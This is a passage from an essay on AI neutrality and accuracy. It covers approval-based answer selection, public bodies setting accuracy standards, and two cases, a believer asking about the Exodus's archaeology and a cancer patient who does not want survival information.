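| Answer | Supporters of tax cuts | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| "No. Nearly all the economists on a major panel reject this." | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| "Economists are evenly divided." | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "No, though growth can recover part of the cost, and some people favour tax cuts for other reasons." | 0.55 | 0.75 |

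None of these answers gets higher approval than another from both sides, so the standard selects the one with the most equal approval, and that answer is false. Opponents might mark it down if they knew how the economists voted, but many people don't. Supporters who sincerely but wrongly think the accurate answers are misleading will mark those down just as harshly. An approval score doesn't show whether a complaint is well founded, and it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both sides shared.

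Approval could still help if accuracy came first. Once the false answer is removed, the third answer is the most neutral of those left. It is as accurate as the first, but supporters like it better because it doesn't present their values as refuted. Approval would then help an AI choose among true answers, and much political slant comes from that choice.

Stray and colleagues might reply that few real disputes separate so neatly. They suspect that most disagreements about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They are often right, and this makes false answers harder to remove. But if the sides' approval also decides which sources count, a group could make any claim respectable by refusing to trust the people who have checked it. For example, a balanced answer to the believer's question, with one paragraph for scripture and one for archaeology, might please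 believers and sceptics equally while wrongly suggesting that excavators are evenly divided.

### Standards set in public

Somebody therefore has to decide which answers are accurate enough, and at present the companies mostly do. The argument for a public authority is that it can hear evidence from both sides, publish its reasons, allow appeals, and answer to voters or courts. Laws against fraud, perjury and false advertising already penalise some falsehoods. Evans and colleagues discuss two kinds of body that either government or industry could set up. Certifiers would test AI systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged later.

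Evans and colleagues warn that politicians could use the rules for censorship or propaganda, and that even honest officials could turn a current mistake into permanent doctrine. At the federal agency with two officials who disagree about tax cuts, a ruling on accuracy could easily depend on the politics of whoever was in charge.

They would reduce the risk by penalising only egregious falsehoods, treating many rulings as provisional, and letting an AI defend any view that it qualifies properly. It could suggest that the Earth is flat, for example, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Officials could then force an AI to add a caveat, but not to drop a view. This protects minority opinions fairly well if the government follows its own rules, but hardly at all otherwise.

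Few people would want a government to rule on whether the Exodus happened. The American philosopher John Rawls, whom Fisher and colleagues quote, described a neutral state as one that does not set out to favour one comprehensive view of life over another. An official verdict on scripture would come close to breaching that neutrality. A regulator could still act against a company whose AI invented an excavation report.

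Public authority has a stronger claim in the patient's case, because medical law already deals with it. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to know any information collected about their health, and requires others to respect a wish not to know. This rule wasn't written for chatbots, but it would suit them, and it doesn't require any official to decide what is true about cancer.

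### Where the positions agree

In these two cases, the positions are closer than their principles suggest. When the believer asks directly, every position except neutrality by refusal allows the AI to tell him what excavators have and haven't found, and what scholars conclude from it. Refusal would leave him without facts he asked for. A community's system might start with what the tradition teaches, and one built for autonomy might say more about the inscriptions. No defensible version lets the AI invent support for his belief or tell him that the archaeology makes his faith worthless, because archaeology can't show that.

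All of these views allow an AI to explain to the patient that "metastatic" means the cancer has spread from where it began, and to offer to discuss what this means for her, including how long people with her diagnosis tend to live, if and when she wants to. If she asks, the AI should answer truthfully and say how uncertain the answer is. Only a view that gave the user's wishes complete priority, or made an exception for merciful lies, would allow the AI to tell her falsely that she will recover.

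The agreement also covers part of the inductive-risk problem. An AI can properly consider a patient's fear or a tenant's risk of eviction when deciding what to raise, how cautiously to word a claim and whether to ask before going on, but not when estimating how likely the claim is to be true.

The positions disagree again when withholding information could harm the user in a way she can't see. Suppose the patient says she doesn't want to hear about survival, then asks whether to start a treatment that would take up most of the next year. Someone who puts her wishes first would have the AI describe the treatment without discussing survival, while someone more concerned with her autonomy would worry that she can't choose sensibly without that information. The AI could tell her that the decision depends partly on her outlook and ask whether she still prefers not to discuss it, but this would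 itself give her some information about it.
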